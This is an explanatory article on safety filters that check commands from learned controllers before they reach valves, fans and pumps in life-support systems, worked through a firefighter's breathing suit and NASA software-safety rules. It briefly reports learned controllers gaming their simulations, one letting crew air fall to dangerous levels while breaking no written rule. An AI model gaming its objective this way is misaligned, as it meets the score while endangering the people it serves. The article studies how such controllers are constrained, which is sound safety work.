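# Safety filters on hardware commands in AI-controlled life-support systems

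## What the controller commands and where the filter sits

A life-support system keeps people alive where they otherwise couldn't survive, such as in a spacecraft, in a submarine, or in a suit worn inside a burning building. It supplies oxygen, removes exhaled carbon dioxide, and keeps pressure, humidity and temperature within a range the body tolerates. On a spacecraft, it also handles water, food and waste, according to *Combining Life Support Systems with Digital Twins* (2026), a University of Stuttgart paper.

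Engineers have proposed running some of these systems with controllers that partly learn their behaviour from data or from practice in simulation. A safety filter is a small, separately checked component between such a controller and the hardware. It receives each command before it reaches a valve, fan or pump, and passes, changes or replaces it to keep the system within stated limits.

A sensor measures something, such as the fraction of oxygen in the air. An actuator, such as a valve, fan, damper or pump, acts on the physical system. The controller is the software that decides what the actuators should do. The command it proposes, before any filter has checked it, is called the candidate command. Because some quantities have no sensor and sensor readings are noisy, the controller works from a state estimate, which is the system's best current figures for quantities such as oxygen fraction.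 Software computes these figures from the sensor readings and a model of the equipment.

### From ground control to learned control

Most life-support control is simple. A thermostat switches a heater on at a set temperature. A PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller computes a correction from the size of the current error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. *Controls and Automation Research in Space Life Support* (Jones, 2019) ranks supervisory control above these. In supervisory control, a central computer adjusts the set points of the individual controllers to suit the system as a whole. NASA at first expected the International Space Station to have supervisory control, but dropped the idea as infeasible while designing the station's life support in the early 1990s. Engineers at mission control instead set each subsystem to run at a prescribed level, according to the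 doctoral dissertation *A Methodology for Resilience-based Design* (Rines, 2023). This takes a very large ground team because the subsystems are too interdependent for the crew on board to manage.

This arrangement works because the station is close. A signal from Mars can take up to 22 minutes each way, so a crew reporting a fault could wait 44 minutes for an answer even if the engineers replied at once. Resupply also takes longer, so every kilogram of oxygen or water must be planned for. Rines adds that nobody can foresee every disturbance, and therefore argues for a controller that adapts to disturbances as they occur.

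*Intelligent Control of Life Support Systems for Space Habitats* (Schreckenghost, Ryan and colleagues, 1998) describes a hand-written program that ran air recycling while four people lived in a sealed habitat for 91 days. *Distributed, Autonomous Control of Space Habitats* (Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Subramanian, 2001) reports that the program ran for 73 straight days with minimal human help, but that it was hard to adapt when hardware changed. Filters clog and pumps break, and even routine recalibration of a sensor meant stopping the software, editing its parameters by hand and restarting it.

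*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error over many simulated runs. A reward function, a formula that scores the outcome of each action, guides the learning. The result is a policy, a rule that turns the observed state into an action.

The first trial used a deliberately crude simulation. Each step stood for an hour, and the software chose how much energy to give the air, water and food processes, how hard the crew worked, and when to draw on stores. Running out of air, water or food ended the mission and brought a 10,000-point penalty. The results were erratic. In one experiment the software kept the mission going for 38 steps, and in another, after more than three times as much training, for 23. With a simple rule of using up the stores first, the mission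 lasted 56 steps.

A genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines candidate plans and keeps the best, did far better and reached about 700 steps. It let the crew's air and water fall to very low levels, then refilled them in pulses from the stores. The simulation ended a mission only after the crew had spent more than three hours on less than a quarter of a unit of air each, against a nominal one unit, so the plan broke no written rule. Probably no one would accept it for a real crew. Kortenkamp and colleagues had listed "safety-sensitive" among the features of the task, and wanted learning methods that could incorporate control limits specified by engineers.

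Later trials used TRACLabs' *BioSim*, which simulates a complete life-support system, including malfunctions, and came from a project with NASA's Johnson Space Center. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Control Life Support Systems*, Klein, Subramanian and colleagues (2004) reported that their learned controller outperformed an expert-designed one by exploiting nonlinearities in the simulation. Those nonlinearities could be real properties of the equipment that the expert had missed or quirks of the simulator, and the score would be the same either way. A Texas Tech University thesis, *Reinforcement learning in the control of a simulated life support system*, applied the method to BioSim's water recovery and extended the mission to nearly 450 days, when something other than water ended it.

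Rines returned to the problem with newer algorithms. The agent learned to run a simulated habitat with eight observed variables and six actions under normal conditions, but struggled to adapt when an unexpected disturbance occurred. Handling such disturbances was the original motivation for learned control.

All of these learned life-support controllers ran in simulation. Other spacecraft functions are further along. In July 2026, the US Air Force Research Laboratory announced that a neural network had steered a small satellite's orientation in orbit without human intervention (AFRL, 2026). Jones doubts that life support will lead in the use of AI. NASA's many attempts to apply AI to life support had not significantly improved its control by 2019. Jones also argues that there is little to practise on, because the only station system is in orbit and hard to reach, while carmakers have refined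 their controls over tens of millions of vehicles.

### The firefighter's suit

*Physicochemical-Neural Fusion for Semi-Closed-Circuit Respiratory Autonomy in Extreme Environments* (Kingston and Johnston, preprint, March 2026) describes a breathing system for firefighters that serves here as a compact example of a safety filter. Kingston and Johnston both work for Galactic Bioware, the company developing the suit, and their performance results come from simulation, so this section describes the design as they present it.

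Ordinary firefighting breathing apparatus vents every breath and lasts about 30 minutes under heavy exertion, whereas the suit recycles the gas. A fan draws exhaled air from the helmet and torso into the scrubber, a canister holding 1 kg of soda lime, which reacts with carbon dioxide and binds it. The reaction needs moisture and produces more, so the dryer, a canister holding 1 kg of silica gel, comes after the scrubber. A valve then adds oxygen from a tank that holds 3 kg, and another fan returns the gas to the suit. A flexible bag called the counter-lung expands and contracts to accommodate each breath.

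The loop is only semi-closed. The suit stays 2 to 5 millibars above the outside pressure so that any leak flows outward and smoke stays out. One-way exhaust valves open when the excess reaches about 5 millibars. The vented gas is mostly nitrogen, but the tank replaces it with pure oxygen, so the oxygen fraction rises each time the suit vents and refills. This is a fire hazard in a burning building. Kingston and Johnston call this enrichment the central control challenge.

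Against it the controller has three commands:

- oxygen injection, a mass flow through a proportional valve (one that can open part of the way);
- fan speed, which governs how fast the gas circulates;
- scrubber bypass, the share of the flow, from none to all, that a damper sends around the soda lime.

Each command changes several quantities at once. Faster circulation can remove more carbon dioxide, but the scrubber then gives off more heat and water. Opening the bypass reduces the heat but lets carbon dioxide rise. Injecting more oxygen raises the pressure, which may open the exhaust valves and start another round of enrichment. Kingston and Johnston argue that separate PID loops, each controlling one variable, cannot resolve these trade-offs and would hold their set points until the tank was empty. The controller affects the exhaust valves only through the suit's pressure, because it has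 no command for them.

### One oxygen command, from sensor to valve

If a firefighter doing steady, moderate work consumes 2.0 litres of oxygen a minute and the exhaust valves lose gas equivalent to another 0.5 litres, Kingston and Johnston calculate that the tank has to supply about 3.6 grams a minute to replace both. The system has to work out that rate, check it and deliver it.

The design first estimates the suit's state with an extended Kalman filter, which predicts the next state from a model of the suit and then corrects the prediction with each new measurement, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. Unlike a safety filter, it does not alter commands. It tracks 18 quantities, including some that a sensor measures directly, such as heart rate, and some that it must infer, such as the spent fraction of the soda lime. It infers that fraction from the carbon dioxide absorbed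 so far and from how much flow the fans achieve at a given speed, since the bed becomes harder to blow through as it reacts. The estimator also tracks its own uncertainty, and the controller is supposed to keep wider margins when that uncertainty grows.

No sensor in the suit measures how much oxygen the wearer uses. A learned metabolic model, a small neural network, estimates it from heart rate, body movement and conditions inside the suit. But a heart also beats faster in heat or when oxygen runs low. If the model attributed every fast pulse to hard work, its estimates would lead to more circulation, the scrubber would release more heat and moisture, and the pulse would climb again. Kingston and Johnston therefore also feed the network the suit's humidity and oxygen fraction, and specify laboratory training sessions that vary humidity, oxygen and workload separately.

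Estimates in hand, the model-predictive controller does the planning. It uses a simplified model to work out what possible sequences of commands would do over the next 15 to 20 seconds, selects the sequence with the lowest cost, issues only the first command in it, and repeats the whole calculation a second later. The cost counts closeness to safety limits, discomfort, abrupt changes of command, and vented gas. The weight on vented gas rises as the tank empties:

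$$\lambda(t) = \lambda_0 \left(\frac{m(0)}{m(t)}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha > 1$$

Here m is the mass of oxygen left. With α = 2, chosen for illustration, the penalty for venting is four times as large when the tank is half empty as when it is full. This lets a planner that looks only 20 seconds ahead account for a mission of unknown length. In the example, it proposes about 3.6 grams a minute.

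A reinforcement-learning policy runs alongside the planner. It is a network of about 5,000 parameters, trained beforehand on thousands of randomised simulated fires. Normally it supplies a warm start, a first guess from which the planner begins its search. If the planner fails or takes longer than 100 milliseconds, the policy's output becomes the candidate command, even though the policy is less transparent than the planner.

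The candidate from either source goes to the safety filter, which in this design computes the nearest permitted command. If 3.6 grams a minute respects every limit, the filter passes it unchanged. If the oxygen fraction is already close to its ceiling, the filter may pass a lower figure instead. Kingston and Johnston want this last check because the policy learned in a simulator and the planner relies on a linear approximation of a nonlinear system.

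*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes the general pattern behind this layout. The filter takes in the system's state and the controller's desired input, then outputs an actual input chosen first for safety and second for closeness to the desired one. Because the filter does not depend on how the controller chose its input, engineers can retrain or replace the controller without verifying the filter again, though Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the controller. A single route from the controller to a valve that bypasses the filter would undo the filter's benefit.

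A filter can reject a command without correcting it. *Combining Life Support Systems with Digital Twins* proposes a scheme for spacecraft in which an agent on the data link checks every actuator command against allowed parameters. If a command fails, the simulation runs again to find another. The hardware presumably keeps following its previous command in the meantime, which may be tolerable in a large habitat, where conditions change slowly, but less so in a spacesuit.

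The filtered command goes to a valve, which does not deliver exactly the flow commanded. Friction holds the valve shut at low voltages, and when it does open, it jumps to between 5 and 15 per cent of full flow. For smaller flows the design sends pulses, one every two to five seconds, whose average matches the command. Kingston and Johnston treat pulsing as a mode for periods of rest, but judging by their own numbers, it may be needed more often. If full flow is the 1 gram per second in their worst-case calculation, the smallest steady flow is between 3 and 9 grams a minute. The example's 3.6 grams a minute may therefore well need pulses too, with the valve at full flow for about a fifth of a second in every three seconds. Wear can also leave such a valve stuck open or closed, and then no command, filtered or not, has any effect on it.

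### Alarms, training penalties and relief valves

Life-support systems already have other protections that are easy to confuse with a filter. One is the alarm, which informs a person who then has to act. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who passed out in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit called out the altitude and told the pilot to pull up, and the instructor shouted over the radio three times, but the pilot was unconscious and could not respond. An automatic system that the Air Force had fitted less than two years earlier rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

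Bad breathing gas can disable its user in much the same way. Kingston and Johnston note that inspired carbon dioxide of 2 to 3 per cent already impairs judgement, and that experienced users of closed breathing equipment may lose some of their sensitivity to it. Their suit has alarms, including one that signals the firefighter to plan a way out when any consumable falls below 25 per cent, but no filter can decide for the wearer to leave the building.

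Penalties act earlier, while a policy is still learning. The suit's reward function subtracts points for approaching the limits, wasting gas and rapidly cycling the oxygen valve, and adds points for staying in operation. A policy trained this way tends to avoid behaviour that lost points, in conditions like those it trained in. But a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh a penalty. The 2001 learner stood to lose 10,000 points for ending the mission and still ended it sooner than the simple rule did. Rines found that a linear penalty for leaving the target oxygen range adapted better to disturbances than a quadratic one, but the agent still struggled in the larger habitat. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish approaches to safe reinforcement learning that change the objective from those that filter the actions. The field calls such a filter a shield. Designers can use both approaches, as they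 do in the suit.

The suit's exhaust valves are relief valves. Unlike software, they should keep working if the computer crashes, because pressure alone opens them. But they respond only to pressure, and only after the gas is already in the suit. If a faulty controller injects far too much oxygen, the valves keep the pressure safe by releasing the gas mixture, but pure oxygen replaces it, so the oxygen fraction around the firefighter keeps rising. A filter with a reliable estimate of that fraction can cut the injection before the gas leaves the tank.

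## Deciding which commands must be blocked

Refusing a command in a life-support system can kill the user, and so can obeying it. Many other machines can stop safely. A filter on a factory press, for example, can refuse any doubtful command, because a press that stays still injures nobody. But a person in a sealed suit keeps using oxygen and breathing out carbon dioxide whatever the hardware does. Cutting the oxygen supply can prevent a fire in the suit, but it can also suffocate the wearer.

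A designer can't write a fixed list of forbidden commands, because the same command can be safe in one state and dangerous in another. Suppose the controller in a firefighter's suit commands two seconds of full oxygen flow at the worst-case rate of 1 gram per second, which would raise the oxygen fraction by about 1.2 percentage points. If the suit holds ordinary air, which is 21 per cent oxygen, the command breaks no limit. At 23 per cent it would take the suit past the fire limit, and at 17 per cent the wearer may need the oxygen urgently. The designer therefore has to work out which states are dangerous, and how each command could lead to them, before deciding what to block.

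### Functions that must work and must not work

NASA safety engineers distinguish must-work functions, whose absence is hazardous, from must-not-work functions, whose unintended operation is hazardous. According to NASA's *SWE-023*, a page of guidance on safety-critical software, projects should write requirements for both. Analysts start by identifying these functions in the first hazard reports, then check each one against NASA's software rules. By the last safety review, they need test results showing that the finished software still satisfies the analysis.

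The guidance gives the example of a solar array, which must stay folded until a certain moment and then open. The software should start up with the deployment hardware switched off and run its commands in the right order before it removes an inhibit, an independent barrier that blocks a hazardous function until removed. The array's two requirements apply at different times, whereas the corresponding requirements for oxygen injection in a breathing suit both apply all the time.

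A hospital ventilator pushes air into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe unaided. Too much pressure can injure the lungs, but without a breath the patient soon runs out of oxygen. If the airway blocks and the pressure climbs, a filter that shuts off the supply and keeps it shut protects the lungs but deprives the patient of oxygen. A better rule would end that one inflation, let the pressure fall, and still deliver the next breath on time.

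The suit's scrubber bypass damper also has to be able to open and close. Opening it too far lets carbon dioxide build up, but Kingston and Johnston want it to open further when the soda lime gets hotter than 80 °C.

### Turning each hazard into a limit

To turn a hazard into a limit, the designer picks a quantity that the system can measure or estimate and a value that it must not cross. Oxygen needs two such quantities. For fire, Kingston and Johnston use the oxygen fraction, which is the share of the gas that is oxygen. For breathing they use its partial pressure, the part of the total pressure that oxygen contributes. Mountain air has the same oxygen fraction as air at sea level, but its partial pressure is lower, so each breath supplies less. They calculate the inspired partial pressure as

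$$P_{iO_2} = (P_s - P_{H_2O})\,x_{O_2}$$

where P<sub>s</sub> is the pressure in the suit, P<sub>H2O</sub> is the share of it due to water vapour, and x<sub>O2</sub> is the oxygen fraction. At 35 °C and 60 per cent humidity, water vapour accounts for about 0.033 atmospheres (atm). A floor of 0.16 atm at sea level then corresponds to an oxygen fraction of about 16.5 per cent.

The table lists what can go wrong with each of the suit's commands. The planner may not cross a hard limit, but it may cross a soft limit and incur a penalty in its objective function.

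| Command error | Hazard | Limit in the design | Source of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen injection too high | Fire | Oxygen fraction at most 0.235 | Guidance from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator |
| Oxygen injection too high for a long time | Lung damage | Maximum cumulative oxygen dose, with no value given | Dose formula from diving and hyperbaric medicine |
| Oxygen injection too low | Oxygen starvation | Inspired oxygen at least 0.16 atm | None cited |
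| Oxygen injection too low | Breathing bag too empty for a full breath | Minimum bag volume, typically 1 to 2 litres | Designers' allowance for normal breathing |
| Scrubber bypass too high | Carbon dioxide poisoning | No hard limit; soft limit of 0.5 per cent | OSHA's eight-hour average for workplaces |
| Scrubber bypass too low | Overheated scrubber | No hard limit; bypass increases above 80 °C | None cited |
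| Fan speed too low | Carbon dioxide poisoning | No hard limit; same soft limit of 0.5 per cent | OSHA, as above |
| Fan speed too high | Extra heat and moisture from the scrubber | No hard limit; humidity target below 60 per cent | Designers' target, partly to stop the visor fogging |

Two further hard limits only keep the planner's forecasts for the oxygen tank and the soda lime from falling below empty.

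The fire ceiling on oxygen has the clearest source of the four hard limits in the table. Safety standards class an atmosphere as oxygen-enriched above about 23.5 per cent oxygen. Materials that stop burning by themselves in ordinary air may burn vigorously in an enriched atmosphere, and they take less energy to ignite. The risk rises gradually, with no sudden change at 23.5 per cent, and OSHA's guidance is for workplaces in general. A suit worn inside a burning building might need a lower ceiling, but it could not be much lower because ordinary air is already 21 per cent oxygen.

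The oxygen floor is less certain. Kingston and Johnston use 0.16 atm as the hard limit, but elsewhere they put the bottom of the safe band at 0.19 atm and note that the heart speeds up to compensate for low oxygen below about 0.18 atm. The higher floor looks more cautious, but it conflicts with the fire ceiling at altitude. By their formula, at about 1,500 metres the suit's moist gas needs an oxygen fraction of 23.5 per cent to supply 0.19 atm, which is exactly the fire ceiling. Above that height, no mixture satisfies both limits. People live in cities at about 1,500 metres, where ordinary air at the suit's temperature and humidity supplies only about 0.17 atm. With a floor of 0.16 atm, the conflict doesn't appear until around 2,800 metres. This makes 0.16 atm the more workable hard limit, and 0.19 atm might serve better as an alarm threshold. The designers still need a physiological source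 for the lower figure, preferably from people working hard in the heat.

The minimum bag volume ensures that the wearer can take the next breath. It may not keep smoke out. The design has no hard limit on suit pressure, which Kingston and Johnston calculate from the volume of the bag:

$$P_s = P_a + k\,(V - V_0)$$

Here P<sub>a</sub> is the outside pressure, k is the stiffness of the bag, V is its volume, and V<sub>0</sub> is its neutral volume, for which the paper gives no figure. At the neutral volume, the pressure in the suit equals the pressure outside. If the neutral volume is larger than the 1 to 2 litre minimum, the suit could lose its protective pressure while the bag is still within its limit. Setting the minimum above the neutral volume would prevent this.

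The dose limit adds very little, because dose only accumulates when the partial pressure of oxygen is above 0.50 atm. At sea level, a suit at the fire ceiling supplies oxygen at about 0.23 atm. Even the 50 per cent ceiling that the design allows in a declared emergency gives about 0.48 atm. At ordinary pressures, then, no dose can accumulate until the suit has exceeded its limit on the oxygen fraction.

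### How quickly a wrong command does harm

The designer also needs to know how long a wrong command can continue before it hurts someone. Kingston and Johnston estimate that the suit holds about 4 moles of gas. A mole is a fixed number of molecules, and at the suit's temperature a mole of gas fills about 25 litres. The two simplified calculations below use that figure but are not results from their simulations. They assume that the gas mixes instantly and that none escapes through the exhaust valves.

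First, suppose the filter blocks all oxygen injection. Assume that the wearer uses 0.075 moles of oxygen a minute, or about 1.7 litres, which is slightly below the preprint's figure for moderate work. The suit starts with 0.84 moles of oxygen, 21 per cent of the total. The body turns oxygen into carbon dioxide, which the scrubber removes, so the total amount of gas shrinks too. After t minutes, the oxygen fraction is

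$$x_{O_2}(t) = \frac{0.84 - 0.075\,t}{4 - 0.075\,t}$$

The oxygen level falls to the floor of 0.16 atm after about 3.2 minutes. This would take about 80 seconds at the preprint's peak consumption of 4.0 litres a minute, and more than 20 minutes at rest. Raising the floor to 0.19 atm reduces the 3.2 minutes to less than one.

The bag may reach its minimum volume before the oxygen runs short. At the same rate of consumption, the bag loses about 1.9 litres a minute, so one that starts with 5 litres would reach that minimum in roughly two minutes.

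Blocking a single injection command does almost no harm, because the planner issues a new command every second and one second without injection lowers the oxygen fraction by only about 0.025 percentage points. Blocking about 190 in a row is dangerous, and a filter with a persistent fault would do this.

For the second calculation, suppose the damper sends all the gas around the scrubber during heavy exertion, when the wearer produces 0.068 moles of carbon dioxide a minute. Three per cent of 4 moles is 0.12 moles, so

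$$t = \frac{0.03 \times 4}{0.068} \approx 1.8 \text{ minutes}$$

if the gas starts with no carbon dioxide in it. It would pass the soft limit of 0.5 per cent after about 18 seconds. In Kingston and Johnston's account of the symptoms, confusion and breathlessness set in at 5 to 7 per cent, which the suit would reach in three to four minutes.

Too much oxygen can break a limit much faster. Kingston and Johnston calculate that five seconds of full flow could raise the oxygen fraction by up to 3 percentage points, from 21 to 24 per cent. The extra oxygen is harmless unless something ignites, but the filter has only a few seconds to act. Holding back a large injection for those few seconds does the wearer very little harm, but holding back all injection for three minutes could be fatal.

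### The missing carbon dioxide limit

In these two examples, full bypass does harm sooner than blocked oxygen, but the filter in the preprint is not required to stop it. Kingston and Johnston list carbon dioxide below 0.5 per cent among the suit's constraints when they summarise its chemistry, but they call that figure a soft ceiling and leave carbon dioxide out of the hard constraints they give the planner. They define the filter as covering each hard constraint, so the filter as specified passes a full-bypass command unchanged if the oxygen fraction, the bag volume and the other listed quantities are within their limits. An actual build might include carbon dioxide, because they also refer to the filter's limits more loosely as safety constraints.

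Such a command needn't come from a malfunction. The controller opens the bypass to cool the scrubber, and it may open it further to make the soda lime last longer as supplies run down. What discourages it from going too far is a penalty in the planner's cost:

$$\ell = \max\left(0,\ \frac{x - x_{\max}}{x_{\max} - x_{\text{nom}}}\right)^2$$

Here x is the carbon dioxide fraction, x<sub>max</sub> is its limit and x<sub>nom</sub> is its normal target. Kingston and Johnston describe a penalty that starts well below 0.5 per cent. But with their limit of 0.5 per cent and target of about 0.2 per cent, this formula gives no penalty until carbon dioxide passes 0.5 per cent. The penalty is 1 at 0.8 per cent and about 69 at 3 per cent. Whether 69 is enough to keep the planner from allowing 3 per cent depends on the weights of its other goals, and Kingston and Johnston don't give those weights.

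In the simulations, the planner kept carbon dioxide under control. The concentration peaked at 0.43 to 0.49 per cent across the three scenarios, against 0.48 to 0.72 per cent for the PID controller. This is some evidence that the penalty works when the planner is functioning properly. However, the scenarios varied the wearer's exertion and the outside temperature, and none involved a faulty controller, which is the case a filter is meant to handle.

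The obvious remedy is a hard limit on carbon dioxide, but the right value is less clear. Kingston and Johnston found no standard for inspired carbon dioxide in self-contained firefighting equipment, so they borrowed OSHA's workplace limit. That limit is an eight-hour average, and most deployments are far shorter. As a hard limit, it would also conflict with their rule for an overheated scrubber, which allows a temporary rise in carbon dioxide. Their emergency limit is 3 per cent, at which the wearer's judgement is already impaired. A hard limit between the two, perhaps with a maximum duration, seems more sensible than either.

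Once the designer has chosen a value, it determines which bypass commands to block. To hold carbon dioxide steady, the flow through the scrubber has to remove it as fast as the wearer produces it. Kingston and Johnston estimate that this takes 344 litres a minute during heavy exertion if the limit is 0.5 per cent, and they want fans that can move at least 400. If the fans move exactly 400 and a share b goes around the scrubber, then

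$$400\,(1 - b) \ge 344, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b \le 0.14$$

The filter would block any sustained bypass above 14 per cent. If the limit were 3 per cent, the scrubber would need only about 57 litres a minute, and the filter could allow a bypass of up to 86 per cent. These thresholds are rough. They assume fresh soda lime, and Kingston and Johnston warn that their estimate overstates the flow a well-sized scrubber needs.

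The fan command matters as much as the bypass command. By the same calculation, no bypass setting holds carbon dioxide to 0.5 per cent at a fan flow of 200 litres a minute, even with the damper closed. The filter therefore has to check the two commands together.

### Hazardous commands in human spaceflight

NASA had rules for computers that control hazardous equipment long before anyone proposed this suit. Its *SSP 50038B, Computer-Based Control System Safety Requirements* (1995) sets minimum requirements for computer control on the International Space Station, including the facilities that develop and maintain the flight software. The station programme uses them for what NASA describes as a rigorous form of software safety analysis. The requirements predate today's learned controllers, and how well they fit those controllers needs to be verified.

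NASA's *8.22*, a handbook page on hazardous commands, defines a command as hazardous if carrying it out by accident, in the wrong order or incorrectly could lead to a critical or catastrophic hazard. A command is also hazardous if it weakens the control of a hazard, for example by removing an inhibit. The definition includes commands that one piece of software sends to another, so it would cover those from the suit's planner. Full bypass and a command to close the oxygen valve would both qualify. A command to switch off the filter or raise one of its limits would also qualify, even though it moves no hardware.

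Before executing such a command, the software should check its prerequisites. NASA lists the correct mode and configuration, the right sequence, working components, verified inputs and parameters within range. For a large bypass, the software could check that the carbon dioxide sensor is working and shows a low level, that the fans are running fast enough, and that the damper can close again. If a prerequisite isn't met, the software should reject the command and alert the crew, the ground operators or the supervising software.

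Rejecting a command works well when it leaves the system in a safe state. For example, a spacecraft's hatch stays shut if the software blocks a command to open it. But the wearer of a life-support device still needs oxygen after the filter rejects an oxygen command, so the filter has to send the valve a different command. A life-support filter therefore needs a replacement for every command it might reject.

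Inhibits have a similar drawback. Two valves in a row make accidental oxygen flow less likely, because both have to open, but they also make it more likely that the wearer gets no oxygen. If each valve has a 1 in 100 chance of sticking closed during a mission, and the two fail independently, the chance of losing the supply is about 2 in 100. Two valves side by side reduce that chance to 1 in 10,000, but either valve can then let in too much oxygen by sticking open, which raises the risk of fire. Adding inhibits makes sense for functions the crew can do without for a while, which excludes oxygen injection.

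The most demanding rule for a filter, from NASA's *SWE-134* design requirements for safety-critical software, is that no single software event or action may initiate an identified hazard. Without a filter, a single wrong decision by the suit's planner to hold the oxygen valve fully open would break this rule within seconds. Adding a filter means that the planner and the filter must both be wrong for this hazard to occur. The rule also applies to the filter, since a persistent fault in it could starve the wearer of oxygen even while the planner sends the right commands.

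Requiring two wrong decisions before a dangerous command can run gives little protection if both can have the same cause. NASA warns against letting a single sensor trigger a critical sequence, including continuous control such as keeping a propellant tank at pressure. If the planner and the filter both rely on the same wrong oxygen reading, that one error can make both decide wrongly. Running the same program on several computers doesn't solve this, because every copy contains the same mistakes. NASA notes that spacecraft usually carry only one primary version of their flight software, even when several computers run it. It also notes that the rules for crewed spacecraft require a way to deal with hazardous software errors in flight.

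*SWE-134* also requires the software to respond to an abnormal condition in time to prevent the hazard. NASA explains that the time available runs from detection to when the harm would otherwise occur. In the bypass example, an alarm set at 0.5 per cent carbon dioxide would sound after about 18 seconds, and the level would reach 3 per cent after about 106 seconds. That leaves at most 88 seconds, minus any sensor delay, to close the damper and start clearing the gas. The gas takes about 20 seconds to mix.

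A filter may not be the best protection. NASA's *ISS Safety Requirements Document* (2019) ranks design changes first among ways to reduce a hazard, followed by safety devices, warning devices and operating procedures. A filter is a safety device, so it ranks below a design change. Kingston and Johnston doubt that control alone can keep the oxygen fraction in the suit low enough, and they favour a design change that would confine the breathing gas to a loop of about 10 litres and fill the rest of the suit with a different gas. They expect this to slow the enrichment roughly tenfold. But the loop would hold only about 0.4 moles of gas, a tenth as much as before, so the other hazards would develop ten times faster. By the same simplified arithmetic, blocked injection would bring the oxygen fraction down to 0.16 in about 19 seconds, and full bypass would bring carbon dioxide to 3 per cent in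 about 11 seconds.

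## Choosing how the filter decides

A safety filter can handle a command in four main ways. It can hold the command within fixed limits, hand control to a simpler controller, predict the consequences and reject a bad command, or make the smallest change that keeps the command safe. These methods differ mainly in how much information the filter needs about the present state and what will happen next. More information lets the filter interfere less often but creates more ways for it to be wrong.

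### Fixed limits

The simplest filter stores a minimum and a maximum for each command and replaces anything outside them with the nearer of the two. Engineers call this clamping. For a command u that may range from −1 to 1, Hobbs and colleagues give the formula

$$\sigma(u) = \max(-1,\ \min(1,\ u))$$

They also describe smooth clamps such as tanh(u), which have no sharp corner at the limit. These clamps alter every command slightly, so 0.5 becomes about 0.46. One more stored number can limit how much the command changes from one step to the next.

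Engineers can test a clamp on practically every input it could receive. It needs no model of the suit and no sensor, so a failed oxygen cell can't affect it. The difficulty is choosing the maximum. By Kingston and Johnston's figures, a firefighter uses 0.25 litres of oxygen a minute at rest and up to 4.0 at peak exertion. With another 0.5 litres a minute lost through the exhaust valves, the maximum has to be at least 6.4 grams a minute, while a resting wearer uses less than 0.4. If a faulty controller keeps asking for 6.4 grams while the wearer rests, the clamp passes every command. The oxygen fraction x then rises at the rate

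$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{(1-x)\,(\dot n_{\text{in}} - \dot n_{\text{used}})}{n}$$

where the two rates are the moles of oxygen injected and consumed each minute, and n is the number of moles of gas. With the suit's 4 moles, the fraction goes from 21 per cent to the fire limit of 23.5 per cent in about 40 seconds. In the separate 10-litre loop that Kingston and Johnston favour for a later design, it takes about 4 seconds.

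A limit on the rate of change can make this worse. Suppose the command can change by at most 0.5 grams a minute each second, to reduce wear on the valve. When a firefighter stops suddenly after a peak effort, the flow takes 12 seconds to fall from 6.4 to 0.4 grams a minute. If consumption drops at once, the surplus raises the oxygen fraction in the 10-litre loop by nearly 4 percentage points. The designer should therefore limit how fast the valve opens but let it close immediately.

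A clamp is still a good first layer. If full flow is 1 gram per second, a maximum of 6.4 grams a minute cuts the highest flow the controller can command to about a ninth. The maximum has to apply to the average flow, because at low flows the design sends pulses that briefly open the valve much wider.

### Switching to a backup controller

The Simplex architecture puts two controllers behind one switch. The main controller normally runs the hardware, and a simpler backup controller, which engineers have verified, stands ready. In the basic version that Hobbs and colleagues describe, each step runs as follows:

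1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor uses a model to compute the state that the command would produce one step later.
3. If the backup could still keep every limit from that state, the switch passes the proposed command to the hardware.
4. Otherwise the switch passes the backup's command.

The monitor has to act before the system reaches a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time, so it is already outside the safe set.

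Carbon dioxide in the suit has a similar lag. In the earlier full-bypass example, the level rises about 1.7 percentage points a minute, and it could rise up to 0.6 points more while the gas mixes after the backup closes the damper. With a hard limit of 1.5 per cent, the filter would have to switch to the backup at about 0.9 per cent, or earlier if the sensor is slow.

Designers can compute the safe set in advance, which makes the check at each step very quick. However, the set is hard to compute for a system with many interacting quantities, and it often comes out smaller than it needs to be, so the backup takes over too often. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup's recovery at every step. This works better for complex systems, but longer simulations are likely to be less accurate.

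The backup also needs a safe condition to aim for. A car can stop, an aircraft can fly in circles, and a spacecraft can coast in a safe orbit. A breathing system has no such resting state, so its backup has to keep matching the oxygen supply to the wearer's consumption until the wearer reaches clean air, and any guarantee ends when the tank is empty.

Kingston and Johnston want the suit to revert to conservative fixed-set-point control if the AI module fails, and such a controller is an obvious candidate for a Simplex backup. In their simulations, the tank lasted 98 to 142 minutes under the fixed-set-point PID controller and 127 to 177 minutes under the planner. The absolute times look doubtful, because they estimate in the same preprint that a full tank lasts about 830 minutes at moderate exertion. Carbon dioxide also rose higher under the PID controller than under the planner, so the PID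 controller would need better tuning before it could count as a verified backup.

### When to hand control back

An unlatched switch returns control to the main controller as soon as the danger condition clears. If the main controller then repeats the command, the switch trips again, and the hardware may flip rapidly between two settings. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter and warn that it can wear out actuators. Wear is already a concern for the suit's oxygen valve.

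A latched switch keeps the backup in control until a separate release condition holds. For example, the backup might close the oxygen valve when the suit's oxygen fraction reaches 23.2 per cent and return control at 22.2 per cent. With the valve closed, the wearer's breathing would lower the fraction to 22.2 per cent in about 17 seconds at peak exertion but nearly five minutes at rest, so a fixed release time would be too late during exertion or too early at rest. Some latched systems require a person to supervise the reset, which is reasonable in a control room but hardly possible for a firefighter in smoke.

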